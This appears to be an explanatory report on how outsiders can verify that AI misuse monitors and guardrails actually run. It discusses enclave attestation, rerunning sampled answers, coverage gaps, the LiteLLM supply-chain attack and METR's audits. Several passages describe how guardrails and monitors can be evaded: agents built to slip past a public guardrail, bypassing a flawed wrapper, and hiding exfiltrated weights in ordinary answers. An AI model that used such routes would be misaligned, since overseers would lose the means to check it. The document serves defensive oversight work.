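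The model provider can do the most about misuse. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, write that a company that controls access to its model can block users, limit how often they send requests, remove features, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. They note that these restrictions are largely unenforceable for models whose weights are public. They also expect companies to hesitate, because restrictions cost money and competitors may not impose them. Providers face the same pressure with a monitor, since they pay for its hardware and may lose customers over its false alarms.

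A hospital that runs its own monitor can keep Ruth's question from the provider, which then has to trust the hospital to act on real alerts. A cloud host normally has no reason to look at the conversations, but it has the technical means to do so.

Auditors and governments usually act too late to stop a particular answer. A government could demand a live feed, but *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting. It is unclear whether existing privacy laws would allow such monitoring in enough detail to be useful. A single request can also involve four countries: the user's, the provider's, the data centre's and the chip maker's.

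The table lists no operator that everyone could safely trust, so a more realistic arrangement is for the provider to run the monitor and for someone else to check that it ran.

### How attestation works

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine. Phones use enclaves to protect fingerprints and encryption keys, and cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing". Someone who can't inspect the machine can still find out which program an enclave is running, through attestation. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe the procedure:

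1. The enclave loads a program and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program at all. This fingerprint is called the measurement, *m*.
2. The program receives a request *x* and produces an answer *r*.
3. The program computes a second fingerprint, *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), and asks for an attestation document.
4. The platform puts *m* and *d* into the document and signs it with a key that it keeps in protected hardware.
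5. The recipient checks the signature against certificates from the company behind the platform, such as Intel or AWS.
6. The recipient computes the fingerprint of the program's public source code and compares it with *m*, then does the same for the request and answer with *d*.

If everything matches, the published program handled this request and produced this answer. The recipient still has to trust the company that signed the document. With AWS's enclaves, AWS both runs the machine and signs the document. A service that already runs on AWS doesn't have to trust anyone new, but the attestation gives no protection against AWS itself.

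### A proof that the guardrail ran

Proof-of-Guardrail (Jin and colleagues, March 2026) addresses a common situation in which a developer offers an AI agent online and advertises a safety check, or guardrail. Users can't tell whether the check runs, and the developer doesn't want to show them the agent's instructions.

They solve this by putting a public wrapper program in the enclave. The wrapper contains the guardrail and its settings, and the enclave measures it before the developer adds the private agent. All requests, answers and tool calls then pass through the wrapper. The measurement therefore covers the guardrail but doesn't reveal the agent.

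The researchers tested the system by running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an AWS enclave with two guardrails, Llama Guard 3 (which Cloudflare's gateway also uses) and Loki, a fact-checking program. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the attestation document in 100, and the answer in another 100. Verification caught every change. These trials show that the software compares the fingerprints correctly, but they don't test the hardware against a skilled attacker.

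| Step | Ordinary server | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 29.7% |
| Writing the answer, Llama Guard test | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 27.8% |
| Writing the answer, Loki test | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 24.8% |
| Creating the attestation | – | 98 ms | – |

Jin and colleagues put the average overhead at 34% and attribute it to encryption and network proxies. Individual times varied a lot, so the percentages are rough. In the Llama Guard test, an answer with its check and attestation took about 3.5 seconds instead of 2.5. Users can verify a proof in 5 milliseconds.

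The enclave also needs a server with more memory, which cost 18.5 times as much as a basic one, though the absolute difference is small (roughly $140 a month instead of $8). But this price covers only the wrapper and the agent's software. The language model behind the agent, GPT-5.1, and Llama Guard both ran elsewhere. The proof therefore shows that the wrapper sent the text to an outside service that offers Llama Guard, but not which model answered. To prove that as well, the operator would have to run the guard model in an enclave too, which would cost much more.

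A valid proof also doesn't show that the guardrail works well. In these tests, Llama Guard caught 54% of the unsafe messages, and the rest would have passed with a valid proof. Only 59% of the messages it flagged were actually unsafe. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and design an agent whose misleading answers get past it. If the wrapper has a security flaw, the agent may be able to bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private agent to written instructions, with no code of its own, and warn developers not to advertise the proof as evidence of safety.

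The design suits a user who wants protection from a careless developer, but it works less well against misuse, because someone who asks for a phishing email will not complain if the guardrail failed to run. For misuse, an outside auditor would have to collect the proofs and compare their number with the number of answers the service delivered. The auditor wouldn't need the conversations, since checking the signature and *m* doesn't require the text. The count of delivered answers would have to come from records that the provider can't easily change.

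### Rerunning a sample of the answers

A provider can check the results afterwards instead of proving which software ran. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose a separate server for this in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. They are mainly concerned with an intruder who takes over the serving machines and smuggles out the model's weights by hiding data in ordinary-looking answers. But because the server checks for any answer the declared model would not have produced, it could also reveal a software fault or a cheaper model running in place of the advertised one.

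The system works in three steps:

1. The server that passes messages between the model and its users logs every request and answer, along with the model version and the random seed.
2. The verification server picks a random sample of the logs and runs it through a trusted copy of the model.
3. Security staff investigate any large discrepancies.

The serving engine uses a number called the seed to make its random choices between likely tokens. With the same seed, the same model should choose the same tokens again, but rounding can change the result. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the total can depend on the order of addition, which on a GPU can depend on how many requests share the batch. In the tests, rounding could have changed the choice for only about 2% of tokens. The verification server estimates how likely the declared model was to choose each token in the log, allowing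 for rounding, and flags the tokens that are too unlikely.

Checking an answer takes less computation than writing it, because the server can read the whole text in one pass. For short texts, Rinberg and colleagues estimate that this makes the hardware three to five times as productive. The server also needs only a sample. If a share *p* of the answers has been altered, the chance that *n* random samples include at least one of them is

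1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With 1% of answers altered, about 460 samples give a 99% chance.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method with 500 prompts and four open models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, all running on vLLM. With the largest model, an intruder trying to avoid detection could use less than 0.5% of the answers' capacity to hide data, so a theft that would otherwise take a day would take more than 200.

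The false-positive rate is less clear, because the paper reports it as below 1% in the abstract and as 0.01% in the list of contributions. The method classifies individual tokens, so a 1% rate would mean about five false alarms in every 500-token answer, while a 0.01% rate would mean about one false alarm in every twenty such answers. A provider would have to measure the rate on its own traffic before relying on the alarms.

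A closely related method, which some of the same researchers developed at the same time, provides stronger evidence that a substituted model can be detected. Rinberg and colleagues report that after 300 tokens it distinguished a model from a version compressed to 4 bits almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.999.

These guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- The verification server is honest, and nobody has tampered with it.
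- The logs are complete, and nobody can change them later.
- An attacker can't predict which answers the server will check.
- An attacker can't choose the seeds.
- Data can't leave by another route, such as the timing of the answers.

A provider can work towards these conditions when defending itself against an intruder. Rinberg and colleagues suggest having independent teams run several verification servers, keeping a server almost entirely disconnected from other networks, and recording the hash of each log entry so that later changes can be detected. The assumptions are much harder to accept when the provider itself is under suspicion, because it writes the logs and supplies the trusted copy of the model. An outside auditor would need access to the weights, which most providers guard closely, and a way to confirm that the logs are complete.

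Rerunning the model's answers doesn't detect misuse, because the email to Dana passes if the declared model wrote it. But an auditor could check the monitor the same way, by running the declared monitor on random exchanges and comparing the new verdicts with the recorded ones. This should be easier than rerunning the main model, since a classifier's score normally involves no random choices. The comparison would reveal whether the provider had weakened the monitor or raised its threshold. The auditor would have to read some conversations or run the comparison in an enclave.

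In theory, a zero-knowledge proof would avoid this problem. It proves mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the weights or the text. Rinberg and colleagues report that such proofs take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of LLaMA-2. At 500 seconds per token, a proof for the 163-token email to Dana would take about 23 hours.

### Answers that never reach the monitor

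Even a perfect monitor misses misuse in traffic it never receives. If harmful exchanges are spread evenly over all traffic, the share that the service catches is

share of traffic monitored × recall of the monitor

In October 2026, the AI evaluation group METR published a pilot study of OpenAI's internal monitoring. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story, about 75% to 94% of the relevant agent traffic was eligible for monitoring. With that coverage, a monitor with 90% recall would catch 68% to 85% of harmful exchanges. The traffic came from agents that OpenAI uses internally, so the figures don't show how well it monitors customer traffic. METR also found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated the fixes.

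Some answers to customers would probably go unchecked for more ordinary reasons. Cloudflare, LangWatch and Microsoft all document cases, described earlier, in which an answer reaches the client without passing a check. A service can therefore deliver unchecked answers even when every component works as designed.

An operator can find such gaps by comparing the number of verdicts with the number of delivered answers. If a service delivers a million answers and records 940,000 verdicts, 60,000 answers went unchecked, whatever the cause. The operator can also test every route at random times with messages that the monitor should flag. This would reveal a relay that records verdicts but delivers flagged text anyway. A relay that fails closed makes gaps easier to notice, because users complain when their answers stop, but it makes the service less reliable.

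### When an intruder gets into the gateway

A gateway stores the access keys for every model it connects to, and every conversation passes through it. This makes it a much more valuable target than any single application behind it. LiteLLM, for example, offers one interface to more than 100 models, according to heise online's *Supply chain attack on LiteLLM*.

In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* reports that these versions stole cloud credentials, login keys for servers and secrets from Kubernetes, a system for managing many programs. Willison's *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (2026) notes that installing the newer version was enough to trigger the theft. PyPI blocked the package within hours.

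The attackers apparently got in through an earlier compromise of Trivy, a tool that scans software for security problems, as Coopersmith (2026) reported in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*. The malicious code had a bug that crashed the machines it ran on, which helped expose the attack. Trend Micro believes the theft might otherwise have continued unnoticed. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) announced a clean version on March 30, built with stricter separation between the steps of a release.

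Although these accounts describe only the theft of credentials, someone with a company's cloud keys may also be able to open its stored conversations. An operator should therefore protect the conversations with a separate key and give the relay only the access it needs.

Attestation would have shown that the gateway's code had changed, but the code also changes with every legitimate update. An operator who unknowingly installed the malicious version would have accepted its fingerprint as the new correct one. Comparing the software with a list of examined versions is safer. LiteLLM published such a list after the attack, with a fingerprint for each version.

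### What outsiders can check today

Ansari's study, published in September 2026, rates 20 ways to govern AI models while people are using them. Fifteen already exist as commercial products in some form, including output filters, rate limits and records of who sent each request. The tools for proving to an outsider that such controls work are much less developed. Google and AWS rent out enclaves, and NVIDIA makes GPUs that support them, but none of the four major services in the study lets customers verify that a model's answer came from an enclave. Ansari estimates that the services could offer this within two or three years, and that a certificate for every answer, showing which model and input produced it, would take roughly five to ten.

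The ratings also assume that whoever runs the model cooperates. Ansari considers 17 of the 20 methods inadequate against a government that runs a model on its own servers, and the other three only partly effective. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgements. A second person rated seven of the methods and agreed on five, with small differences on the other two. The evidence comes from product documentation saved in May 2026, so some services may have changed since.

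Auditing is harder because the services work differently, so an auditor would need a different test for each. AWS sells a filter that customers configure, and Anthropic enforces its rules on its own servers. OpenAI offers a free checking service that developers call separately, while Google lets developers set a threshold for each category of harm. The main legal thresholds that Ansari reviewed don't help, because they depend on the computation used to train a model and impose no duties concerning individual answers.

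Outsiders therefore depend mainly on the access companies choose to give them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies.

In October, METR published a review of the section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on models that misbehave in high-stakes settings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after feedback from the company but kept all its conclusions. The review didn't cover misuse by customers, but an auditor who judged a misuse monitor from the provider's own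 report alone couldn't confirm that the report was complete.

Anthropic engaged these reviewers before it announced wider access for METR. Six METR staff can now use its internal systems almost as its own risk team does, and the company can't veto publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. It can still remove confidential details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but readers can't check most of the reasoning.

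*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no powers that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The objection about powers is the most serious for a relay, because an evaluator who finds an unmonitored route can report it but can't make the company close it. Even so, evaluators' access has produced information that outsiders could not have obtained otherwise, such as the estimate of OpenAI's monitoring coverage.

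In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and a report quoted in *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) calls it nonbinding. On December 3, the companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. The deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), so the auditors may start work before there is a common standard to audit against.

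How useful these audits are for checking a relay will depend on what the auditors can do. To establish that a misuse monitor works, they would need to compare the number of verdicts with the number of delivered answers, rerun the monitor on a random sample of exchanges, and send test messages without warning. They would also need permission to publish what they find.
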